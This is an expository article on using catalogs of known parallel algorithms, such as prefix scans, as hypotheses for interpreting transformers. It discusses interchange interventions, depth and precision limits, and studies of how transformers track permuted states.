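# Catalogs of known parallel algorithms as hypothesis libraries for mechanistic interpretability

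## Circuits, parallel algorithms and what it means for them to match

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining and altering the network's internal parts. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but training sets its parameters automatically, so nobody writes down the method the network follows. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the job to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the parameters correspond to the binary and the architecture to the machine that runs it. This work usually yields a circuit (the part of the network's computation graph said to produce a given behaviour) and an account of what each piece of the circuit does.

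Some of the circuits that researchers have recovered follow known algorithms from computer science or numerical analysis, or close variants of them. Researchers could therefore keep a catalog of known algorithms, especially parallel ones, and treat each entry as a hypothesis about what a network might be computing. It is unclear whether this would make interpretability faster and more precise, or mostly lead researchers to see familiar structure that the model does not use.

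### A transformer as a parallel machine

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. These vectors together form the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

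$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Attention, written Attn, is the only component that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and in each head every position computes a query, a key and a value from its own vector. The head compares a position's query with the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and writes the weighted average of the values back to that position. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. Every component only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals the input embedding plus everything the components wrote, and a researcher can examine what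 each one contributed.

A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time. Computing layer 8 at position 500 requires outputs from layer 7, but not layer 8's output at position 499. A transformer therefore resembles a bank of processors working in step, with one processor per position and one round per layer.

A parallel algorithm is a procedure designed for just such a machine, with steps that can run at the same time on many processors. Two quantities measure it. Depth is the number of steps that must follow one another, and work is the total number of operations. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions, each waiting for the last, so depth and work are both seven. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, still takes seven additions but has a depth of only three. (Prefix scan, a method that recurs in this literature, produces all the running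 totals in a similarly small number of rounds.)

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, made the resemblance exact using Massively Parallel Computation, a standard model of distributed computing. In this model, many machines with limited memory work in rounds, computing privately and then exchanging a limited number of messages. They proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any deterministic protocol that takes R rounds, and that a protocol can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. The proofs allow arbitrary computation within each position, and the construction of transformers from protocols is only interesting when each machine's memory grows more slowly than the fourth root of the input length. The results describe what a transformer of a given depth could do, but training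 might produce something else.

Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on one task, which asks for k successive lookups: find where the current token last occurred, move to the token that followed it, and repeat from there. Done one at a time, the lookups take k dependent steps. A parallel method that doubles the length of the jump at each layer needs only about log k layers, and they proved that efficient transformers cannot do substantially better. The trained transformers showed the same depth threshold and learned something similar to the theoretical construction. This is a very clean case for the catalog idea, though the task was built to suit it.

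The fixed number of layers also limits what a transformer can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) places transformers with limited numerical precision inside TC⁰, a complexity class of problems that can be solved in constant time with enough processors. It argues that any architecture as easy to parallelise will probably face similar limits. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe how this limit appears in practice when a network has to track a state that depends on the previous state and the next input. If the network makes these updates one by one, each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the one before, until the layers run out. For some update rules, a shorter computation can replace a long chain of updates. About log n layers are enough to recognise strings of length n in a regular language (the kind that a machine with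 finitely many states can check). Mozer and colleagues point out that the proof of this result shows that such a solution can exist, but not whether training will find it.

The catalog is limited to parallel algorithms because a transformer with, say, twelve layers cannot carry out a textbook procedure's thousand dependent steps one by one in a single pass. A researcher can rule out such a procedure before running any experiment.

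### Does the network use the sum of the first two numbers?

Suppose a network receives three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. It might add x and y first and then z, add y and z first and then x, or add all three at once, since a single neuron can compute a weighted sum of many inputs. All three methods always give the same answer, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses this example to explain how an experimenter can look inside the network.

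The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. If a probe recovers x + y from some layer, the information is present there. It does not follow that the network uses it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, adds a further problem: a powerful probe may work the quantity out for itself, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the network. Geiger and colleagues constructed a tiny network that makes the gap between presence and use plain. It has three internal units, which compute

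$$a = x + y, \qquad b = x + y + z, \qquad c = z$$

and its output is simply b. A probe reads x + y from unit a without error. But a has an output weight of zero, so it has no effect on anything.

An experimenter has to intervene to detect this. Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another to see which ones affect the output. In Kendiukhov's example, the experimenter stores one component's activation while a language model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then inserts it into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component has a causal role in recalling the city. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while patching in this direction tests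 whether restoring it is sufficient. In practice, small circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance.

An interchange intervention compares the network with an algorithm by making the same swap in both, which neither technique does by itself. For example, to test the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first, we can use the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). We run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace the intermediate sum, 3, with 9, the sum from the other input. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation suspected of holding x + y with the corresponding activation from the run on (4, 5, 6). An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. In the tiny network above, patching unit a leaves the output at 6, so the hypothesis fails for that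 unit, even though the probe had succeeded there.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the two agree over many such swaps:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \,\right]$$

D is a set of input pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s. $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on b when location L is set to the activation it had on s, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on b when its variable V is set to the value it had on s. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind the measure. It shows that ordinary mediation analysis, the framework behind many ablation and patching studies, is a special case in which the algorithm has only an input, an intermediate and an output variable.

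The results are less clear for a trained language model. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from OpenAI, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. They then tested seven candidate variables at every layer: each number alone, each sum of two, and the total. A network can spread one variable across many neurons, so they used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the activations to swap. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers was only partly accurate, though it scored better than the other two pair sums, probably because a position in GPT-2 cannot draw on later tokens. Only the total scored perfectly at every layer, but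 it is uninformative as a hypothesis because it doesn't specify how the network adds the numbers.

Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret an IIA of 70%, since the account could be mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest assigning different inputs to different candidate accounts and reporting what share of the inputs gets a non-empty explanation at a given accuracy. This at least shows when a researcher has raised the accuracy by explaining fewer inputs.

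### Starting from a circuit or starting from an algorithm

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts mechanistic interpretability methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, usually by intervening on components one at a time, and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the activations for places that behave like its variables, using IIA as the score. The test for x + y uses what-then-where.

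A catalog mainly serves the what-then-where strategy, which needs a candidate algorithm to begin. It could also help someone who has found a circuit but cannot tell what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes reverse engineering as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation, and a list of known algorithms would be of some use at the description step, whichever strategy is used.

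Méloux and colleagues remark that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and that earlier work proposed a few by hand. A catalog would fill this gap. Geiger and colleagues recommended borrowing candidates from linguistics and cognitive science. Few datasets come with a known algorithm, but in their main experiment a tree-shaped logical procedure had generated the labels for a set of sentence pairs. That procedure served as the candidate, so they could test whether a network trained on the labels had internal states that matched the nodes of the tree. BERT, a language model from Google, reached 88% accuracy on the task, and its internal states partially matched the tree. A simpler recurrent network reached 46% and showed no such structure.

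Even with a candidate, the search takes a lot of computing time. The BERT study tested 14 nodes of the tree against 11 layers. Those 154 experiments averaged 1.15 hours each, for a total of about 177 hours on one family of hypotheses. Hardware has improved since 2021, and gradient-based search is quicker than trying every location, but the total time still grows with the number of catalog entries. Anyone using a catalog with hundreds of entries would need ways to discard most of them before running the slow tests.

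Hypotheses can also come from a language model instead of a catalog. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a language model receives observations of a component and must propose a falsifiable claim about what the component computes, which positions it operates on and what it contributes downstream. When a hypothesis fails, the next one must address the failure. Such a model was presumably trained on the same textbooks that a catalog would draw on, so a written catalog needs to offer more than the algorithms' names, above all precise predictions that somebody has checked.

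### Behavioural, causal and weight-level matches

Saying that a network "implements" an algorithm can mean several things, and the evidence needed differs a good deal between them.

A behavioural match means that the algorithm and the network produce the same outputs, ideally including the same mistakes. It supports predictions about similar inputs, but it doesn't justify conclusions about how the network computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Comparing outputs can still rule out candidates, since an exact algorithm cannot on its own explain a network that makes systematic errors.

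A circuit and an algorithm match causally when changing corresponding intermediate values has the same effect in both, which IIA measures. If the score is high, a researcher can say that a location in the network plays the role of a variable in the algorithm on the inputs and swaps tested, and can predict what altering it will do. The claim covers only the variables tested. It also doesn't rule out other algorithms, since Méloux and colleagues found small networks in which several incompatible candidates scored perfectly.

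For a weight-level match, the researcher derives the network's update rule from its parameters and shows that it is the algorithm's rule. The three-unit network makes this easy. Multiplying out its weights gives

$$0 \cdot (x+y) + 1 \cdot (x+y+z) + 0 \cdot z = x + y + z$$

which holds for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried, and shows at a glance that the unit holding x + y is idle. Judged by outputs alone, the same network matches "add x and y, then add z" perfectly. The swap refutes that match and the weights explain why.

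In larger networks such derivations usually need approximations, and the conclusion is only as good as those approximations. The derivations are hard even for small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases made up of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on algorithmic tasks. *AlgZoo* concludes that the field is not close to fully understanding these networks by ARC's own demanding standard. For language models with billions of parameters, researchers can usually expect at most a causal match that covers part of the behaviour.

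### The case for a catalog, and the nearest things to one

Part of the hope is that starting from a known algorithm will save time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists researcher hours and slow iteration among the main drawbacks of mechanistic analysis, and for a known algorithm, the intermediate values, their order and the required depth have already been worked out. Researchers can also test the hypothesis more sharply, because they can write down what a probe should find and what a swap should produce before looking at the network. Such predictions are much easier to refute than a vague explanation composed afterwards.

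Some evidence suggests that trained networks contain algorithms simple enough to list. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converts trained transformers into programs in RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Its method prunes the transformer and replaces learned components with simple primitives where this preserves the model's behaviour. Transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in training yielded short, readable programs. These were small models trained on formal problems, where one would expect the idea to work best.

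A researcher who starts from a catalog risks finding its algorithms in networks that don't use them. A probe can succeed on a quantity that the network ignores, and the researcher may mistake a middling IIA for a noisy confirmation. The catalog also contains only algorithms that people have thought of. A research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes a hypernetwork (a network that generates the weights of other networks) that produced two unanticipated algorithms for a simple task involving absolute values. If tiny networks do this on such a simple task, a catalog of textbook methods will be incomplete. The summary proposes collecting algorithms from networks in this way to build a library that can guide later decoding.

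As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built a general catalog of parallel algorithms for interpreting neural networks. The closest in form is the *Zoo of Known Circuits*, an informal online list of mechanisms that researchers have already found in models. It gives each mechanism's function, location and sometimes its signature, meaning the measurements that would reveal it. For example, the signature of a "previous token head", which attends to the token just before the current one, is a diagonal stripe in the attention pattern. The list is useful for recognising a known circuit in a new model, but it leaves out algorithms that nobody has yet found in a model. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks whose algorithms are left for others to discover. RASP programs would be convenient catalog entries because an experimenter can run them and intervene on their variables, which is most of what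 an interchange test requires.

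## Building a catalog: what each entry records and which entries to keep

Computer scientists have been documenting algorithms for decades, so much of the material for a catalog already exists. Most of them wrote for other purposes, and every existing collection lacks something an interpretability researcher would need.

### Existing collections

The oldest material comes from parallel computing. Hillis and Steele (1986) described algorithms for machines with tens of thousands or even millions of processors. The number of processors grows in proportion to the number of items, and the running time typically grows with the logarithm of the number of items. A transformer similarly has one processor per position and few rounds available. Guy Blelloch's 1990 account of prefix scan is from the same literature. Harris, Sengupta and Owens cite it in *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA* for the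 point that running totals can be computed in parallel, though they seem to require sequential computation. Texts like these are reliable, but each presents its algorithms differently, and the reader has to extract the intermediate values.

AlgoWiki, an online encyclopedia of algorithms, describes each algorithm with a fixed template (Voevodin, Antonov and Dongarra, 2015, *AlgoWiki*). Ten sections cover properties that do not depend on the computer, including the formulas, the number of operations, a graph of which operation feeds which, the number of parallel steps given unlimited processors, and the numerical stability. Seven more cover performance on actual supercomputers, which is of no use here. The template is the best available model for a catalog entry, but its designers had supercomputer programmers in mind, so it has no section for what a probe would find inside a network.

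CLRS-30 includes the intermediate values. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) started with 94 algorithms and data structures from a standard algorithms textbook, kept 30 algorithms, and recorded the state of each one as it runs. They call these records "hints" and point out that all sorting algorithms produce identical outputs, so only the hints distinguish insertion sort from quicksort. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the same 30 algorithms to text for use with language models.

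The selection is poorly suited to interpretability because it excludes modular arithmetic and numerical solvers, which account for some of the best-known matches in trained networks. Veličković and colleagues dropped algorithms with numerical outputs because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. This removed linear programming and most of number theory. They also dropped merge sort because it needs extra memory.

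Most textbook algorithms are also sequential. Veličković and colleagues compressed loops that a parallel network could finish in one step, but a sequential algorithm still leaves most of a network idle. In *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) calculate that when a network with n nodes executes such an algorithm, at most about one node in n does useful work at any step. They trained graph neural networks on parallel and sequential algorithms for searching, sorting and finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another). The parallel algorithms took far less time to train and predicted better, often by a wide margin. Because the networks were trained on the hints as well as the answers, the experiment shows which algorithms are easy to teach. A network trained only on the answers might learn a different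 algorithm.

Programs in RASP, the transformer-like language introduced earlier, are another source. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs, each compiled into a working transformer with a tool called Tracr. Thurnherr and Scheurer had hoped that GPT-4 would write the programs, but only 49 of its attempts were correct, so they wrote the rest by hand. Most of the programs are tiny, typically with about six RASP operations. One replaces each item in a list with 0 or 1 according to whether its position is even or odd.

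Compiled weights also differ greatly from trained ones, since most of them are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *InterpBench* by training new transformers to follow known circuits. During training they made matching swaps in the circuit and the network, rewarded agreement, and penalised any component outside the circuit that affected the answer. The collection has 86 such transformers. Of these, 85 are based on RASP programs, and 59 of those programs come from TracrBench, so the two collections overlap heavily. Both are useful for checking whether a method can recognise an algorithm known to be present, but not for finding out which algorithms ordinary training tends to produce.

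The collection closest to the catalog idea is *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025). It gathers theorists' constructions for programming algorithms into a transformer's parameters and suggests using them as idealised circuits when analysing real models. Its tables show whether each construction is exact and what kind of attention it needs. For example, an MLP can compute the larger of two numbers exactly but can only approximate their product. The tables list the operation "fetch the previous position" for two idealised kinds of attention that pick out positions sharply, but not for the softmax attention in real models, which always spreads some weight elsewhere. The paper also lists several ways to encode true and false, none of which has every desirable property. A catalog entry should therefore specify the value that a network holds and leave the encoding open.

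### Precedents in software

In the 1980s, researchers studying program comprehension built similar libraries for ordinary programs. These libraries contained programming plans, which are stock fragments such as "keep a running total" or "search until found", and the researchers wrote tools to look for them in unfamiliar code. The tools struggled when a programmer had interleaved two plans or used a trick missing from the library, and they slowed down badly on larger programs.

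Disassemblers, which turn compiled programs back into readable instructions, use a cruder method with more practical success. IDA Pro, a popular one, comes with a database of byte patterns from known library functions and labels any function that fits a pattern. A different compiler version or optimisation setting can change the bytes, and IDA Pro then fails to recognise the function. Short functions sometimes share a pattern, which leads to ambiguous or wrong labels.

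Like bytes, the weights from two training runs can be quite different even when they encode the same algorithm. A catalog for neural networks would therefore do better to describe values and how they flow, as the plan libraries did, although this makes the search slower.

### The contents of an entry

A usable entry needs eight fields: the task, the intermediate values, the data flow, the depth, the work, the precision required, the inputs on which the method errs, and the signature used to recognise it. AlgoWiki's template covers most of these. Whoever builds the catalog would have to work out the predicted errors and signatures from scratch, since a textbook algorithm makes no errors and nobody needs a signature to recognise it.

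The error field matters because a network may run a correct algorithm with imperfect parts. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones. A single transformer layer can solve it if attention counts the ones and the MLP reduces the count to odd or even. The MLP has to learn that reduction separately for each count, so it may fail on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences with about half ones and found that accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from a half. A method that updates one bit with each new symbol never stores a count, so it should not fail in this way. The pattern of mistakes could therefore help a researcher tell the two methods apart before examining the network's internals.

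### Prefix scan on eight numbers

Prefix scan, which computes all the running totals of a list, is a good first entry because several well-known algorithms compute the same function. For the numbers 1 to 8, the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36. The sequential method adds each number to the previous total, which takes seven additions that must be done one after another.

In the Hillis-Steele scan, every position adds the value held some distance to its left, and the distance doubles each round. Writing $x_j^{(r)}$ for the value at position j after round r, the rule is

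$$x_j^{(r)} = \begin{cases} x_{j-2^{r-1}}^{(r-1)} + x_j^{(r-1)} & \text{if } j > 2^{r-1} \\ x_j^{(r-1)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the eight numbers it runs as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | |
| After round 1 (distance 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 7 |
| After round 2 (distance 2) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 6 |
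| After round 3 (distance 4) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 | 4 |

That makes 17 additions in three rounds. The method saves time by repeating work. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2024) define a work-efficient parallel algorithm as one that does at most a constant factor more work than the best serial algorithm. This scan is not work-efficient because its work grows as n log n.

Blelloch's scan passes the test by going up and down a tree. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full procedure. Given the numbers 1 to 8, the scan first goes up the tree, adding neighbours to get 3, 7, 11 and 15, then adding those in pairs to get 10 and 26, and then 36. On the way down, it replaces the 36 at the top with 0. Each block then sends the value it received to its left half, and sends that value plus the left half's sum to its right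 half. The right half of the whole sequence therefore receives 0 + 10 = 10, and the pair (7, 8) receives 10 + 11 = 21. The result is 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, where each entry is the sum of the numbers before that position. This takes 14 additions, seven in each direction, although three of them only add zero. A variant in MIT's *Parallel Prefix* (2004) includes each position's own number in its total and needs 11 additions.

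These methods produce the same running totals but different intermediate values. After two rounds of the Hillis-Steele scan, position 6 holds 18, the sum of 3, 4, 5 and 6. Blelloch's scan never computes this sum because it crosses the boundaries of the tree's blocks, and the sequential method never computes it either. Both parallel methods do store 3 + 4 = 7. If an experimenter changes this 7 to 17 in the Hillis-Steele scan, the totals at positions 4, 6 and 8 rise by ten, while those at 5 and 7 stay the same because they are built from other partial sums. In Blelloch's scan, the same change raises every total that covers at least the first four numbers by ten. The sequential method never stores 3 + 4, so it has no corresponding value to change.

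A complete entry for the Hillis-Steele scan might look like this.

| Field | Hillis-Steele scan |
|---|---|
| Task | All running totals of n numbers, or all running combinations under any associative operation |
| Intermediate values | After round r, each position holds the sum of the last $2^r$ inputs, or of all inputs so far if there are fewer |
| Data flow | In round r, each position reads itself and the position $2^{r-1}$ places earlier |
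| Depth | log₂ n rounds, rounded up: 3 for 8 inputs, 7 for 100 |
| Work | n log₂ n − n + 1 additions when n is a power of two: 17 for 8 inputs |
| Precision | Enough to store the largest total: 6 bits for 36 |
| Inputs on which it errs | None in exact arithmetic. With only R rounds, totals are correct up to position $2^R$ and too small afterwards if the inputs are positive |
| Signature | Attention to positions 1, 2 and 4 places back in successive layers; readable window sums; the pattern of swap effects described above |

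The task field mentions associative operations, meaning those where the grouping does not affect the result. Addition is one, and so is carrying out one rearrangement of a set of objects after another. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, use a scan for updates of the form $v_t = a_t v_{t-1} + b_t$. Two such updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form:

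$$a_2(a_1 v + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,v + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

When the operation is associative, a scan can combine the updates in pairs before the starting value is known. Yau and colleagues explain that without associativity, the grouping affects the answer, so a scan may disagree with the left-to-right method. In that case, the outputs alone can be enough to identify the algorithm.

A catalog should record which architectures contain each algorithm by design. Feng and colleagues, for example, build the scan into the software that trains their recurrent networks, so a researcher who found it there would only be rediscovering their design choice.

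*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides some evidence that the same kind of difference appears in real activations. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP algorithms, four that sort and two that count, to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They produced 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their internal representations. The similarity scores separated the individual algorithms, and the sorting methods were far more similar to one another (0.43 on average) than to the counting methods (0.01). Sun and Toneva forced each network to follow its algorithm, so networks trained in the ordinary way may not separate as clearly.

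### Ruling out entries by depth and precision

Suppose a twelve-layer transformer reads 100 inputs and must track something that changes with each one. At one update per layer, the sequential method needs about 100 layers, which is too many. The Hillis-Steele scan needs only seven. Blelloch's scan needs 14 rounds as written, and it would still take up roughly the whole network after removing the rounds that only add zero or compute an unused total. Parallel programmers prefer Blelloch's scan because it does less total work, but it is the worse candidate here. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, and reducing work matters little because every attention layer compares all pairs of positions anyway.

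The same check works for other AlgoWiki entries. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, has a parallel depth of log₂ n, or seven steps for 128 values. The basic Cholesky factorisation, a standard method for solving certain linear equations, needs n steps of square roots, n − 1 of divisions and n − 1 of multiplications and additions. For a 100 × 100 matrix that is 298 steps, so no twelve-layer network can run it step by step in a single pass.

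Depth alone is not enough to rule out an entry, because a layer could carry out several updates at once by memorising the result of every possible run of inputs, as Liu and colleagues note. Twelve layers could cover 100 inputs if each layer handled a run of nine. With two possible symbols there are only 512 such runs, which a network could plausibly memorise, but with 60 symbols there are about 10¹⁶, which is too many. An entry therefore needs a width limit as well as a depth limit. Both limits apply only to a single pass, because a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back gains depth with every token.

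Complexity theory gives more general limits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. Transformers of limited precision fall within this class. In NC¹, circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has only two inputs. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Liu and colleagues track a system with finitely many states in a logarithmic number of layers, using a prefix scan that combines state changes instead of numbers. For many such systems, a fixed number of layers is enough at any input length, because the systems break down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be reset.

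Some systems, such as tracking five objects as they are shuffled, do not break down in this way. Liu and colleagues proved that, with limited precision and reasonable width, no fixed number of layers can solve such tasks at every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class, which they conjecture is false. A catalog can therefore discard any fixed-depth entry listed as solving such a task at all lengths. The theorem excludes very little for a particular network on 100 inputs, because the seven-round scan already fits.

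The direction of data flow also rules out some entries. If a network stores each block's value at the block's last position, Blelloch's scan has to send values from there to an earlier position in the left half, which a transformer that generates text cannot do. The variant in MIT's notes reads only from earlier positions, so it can stay in the catalog.

Limited precision is a problem for a different kind of candidate. One attention head can average all the positions so far, which gives the running total up to a known factor in a single layer. For plain addition, this takes less depth than any scan, yet a catalog copied from parallel-computing texts might well leave it out. Distinguishing 600 ones from 601 among 1,000 tokens requires resolving a difference of 0.001 in the average, but bfloat16, a number format widely used in training, represents values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about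 0.004. A network storing its activations in that format would have to spread the exact count over several of them. Averaging also discards order, so it cannot replace a scan for shuffles. A scan over shuffles of five objects needs only enough precision to tell 120 arrangements apart, however long the sequence.

### Why a possible algorithm may not be the learned one

Proving that some network could run an algorithm is weak evidence that a trained one does. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) makes this clear, though its aim is different. It gives a procedure that converts essentially any circuit into a neural network by replacing each gate with a small network that emulates it. The number of neurons grows with the complexity of the circuit. A network with enough neurons and layers can therefore represent nearly every entry in a catalog. Testing whether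 an algorithm can be represented is informative only when the test is limited to networks the size of the one being studied, and even then, passing is only a reason to keep the entry on the list.

Training favors some solutions over others, and the constructions don't show which. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs. On every finite-state task they tried, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy, but training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it went on. Their proofs describe several incompatible ways to solve the tasks. Some attention patterns in the trained models resembled one of the constructions, but Liu and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the networks had learned the algorithms in their proofs.

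## Turning entries into tests: how transformers track a changing state

Liu and colleagues had shown that a transformer could track a changing state with a prefix scan, but not whether trained transformers do. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested this much as a researcher with a catalog would. They wrote down four candidate algorithms, worked out what activation patching and probing would show if a network used each one, and compared those predictions with results from trained networks.

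### Shuffling objects

In their task, a model reads a sequence of permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, and must output the arrangement after every step. For example, 42315 moves the first object to fourth place and the fourth to first, so ABCDE becomes DBCAE. If 12534 comes next, it moves the third object to fifth place, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, which gives DBAEC. The six permutations of three objects form a group called S3, and the 120 permutations of five objects form S5.

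David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC¹, the class with logarithmic circuit depth, can be rewritten as a problem about shuffling five objects. That class includes simulating a finite-state machine and evaluating a true-or-false expression, so S5 stands for state tracking in general. But the theorem is about how hard problems are, and a language model need not translate a story into permutations to follow it. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for ordinary text.

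The parity of a permutation matters a great deal for the results. Every permutation can be made from a series of two-object swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same whichever swaps are used. The parity of a sequence of permutations depends only on how many odd ones it contains, so a network can find it by counting them, regardless of order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements.

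### Four candidates and their signatures

Let $a_t$ be the action at position t, $s_t = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_t$ the state after that action, and $h_t^{(l)}$ what position t holds after layer l. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own action.

The sequential algorithm applies one action per layer, from left to right:

$$h_t^{(l)} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } l < t-1 \\ s_t = s_{t-1}\,a_t & \text{if } l \ge t-1 \end{cases}$$

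With eight actions, the last position has its answer after layer 7.

A constant-depth parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. One exists for three objects, because every permutation in S3 is a rotation, possibly followed by a swap, and moving a swap past a rotation reverses the rotation's direction. A network could count the swaps before each position, use the count to give each rotation a plus or minus sign, and add the signed rotations modulo 3. For five objects, as noted earlier, probably no such algorithm exists.

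The associative algorithm combines neighbouring blocks of actions:

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_{t-2^{l-1}}^{(l-1)}\; h_t^{(l-1)} \qquad \text{if } t > 2^{l-1}$$

Otherwise the position keeps its current value. This is the Hillis-Steele scan from the catalog, with composition in place of addition. On a sequence of eight actions, the last position holds $a_7a_8$ after layer 1, $a_5a_6a_7a_8$ after layer 2 and the product of all eight after layer 3.

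The scan hypothesis has roots in circuit complexity research of the 1980s. Liu and colleagues brought it to transformers with the scan over state changes described earlier, which needs only modest width. For a system with |Q| states, the vand attention widths grow in proportion to |Q|, and the MLP width in proportion to |Q|². Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, give a further reason to expect something like this scan. They proved that a two-layer network needs a width exponential in the sequence length to learn products of group elements perfectly, whereas a deeper network can combine adjacent pairs in a logarithmic number of layers.

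The parity-associative algorithm splits the state in two. Early layers compute the parity $\epsilon_t$ of every state by counting. A scan then handles whatever else is needed to identify the state, the "parity complement" $\kappa$:

$$\kappa_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{comp}\left(\kappa_{t-2^{l-1}}^{(l-1)},\; \kappa_t^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Li and colleagues deliberately left the function comp unspecified.

To turn these rules into predictions, they used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They took a clean sequence and made a corrupted copy with a different first action. They then ran the network on the corrupted copy while restoring the clean activations at one layer, for every position up to some point. The score measures how far the output returns to the clean answer:

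$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

Suppose there are eight actions and the network follows the associative rule. After layer 1, position 2 holds $a_1a_2$ and passes it on, so the last position no longer depends on anything stored at position 1. The information the last position needs is at position 4 after layer 2 and at position 8 after layer 3. An experimenter therefore has to restore the first 2 positions after layer 1, the first 4 after layer 2 and all 8 after layer 3, and restoring fewer has no effect. Under the sequential rule, the corresponding numbers are 2, 3 and 4.

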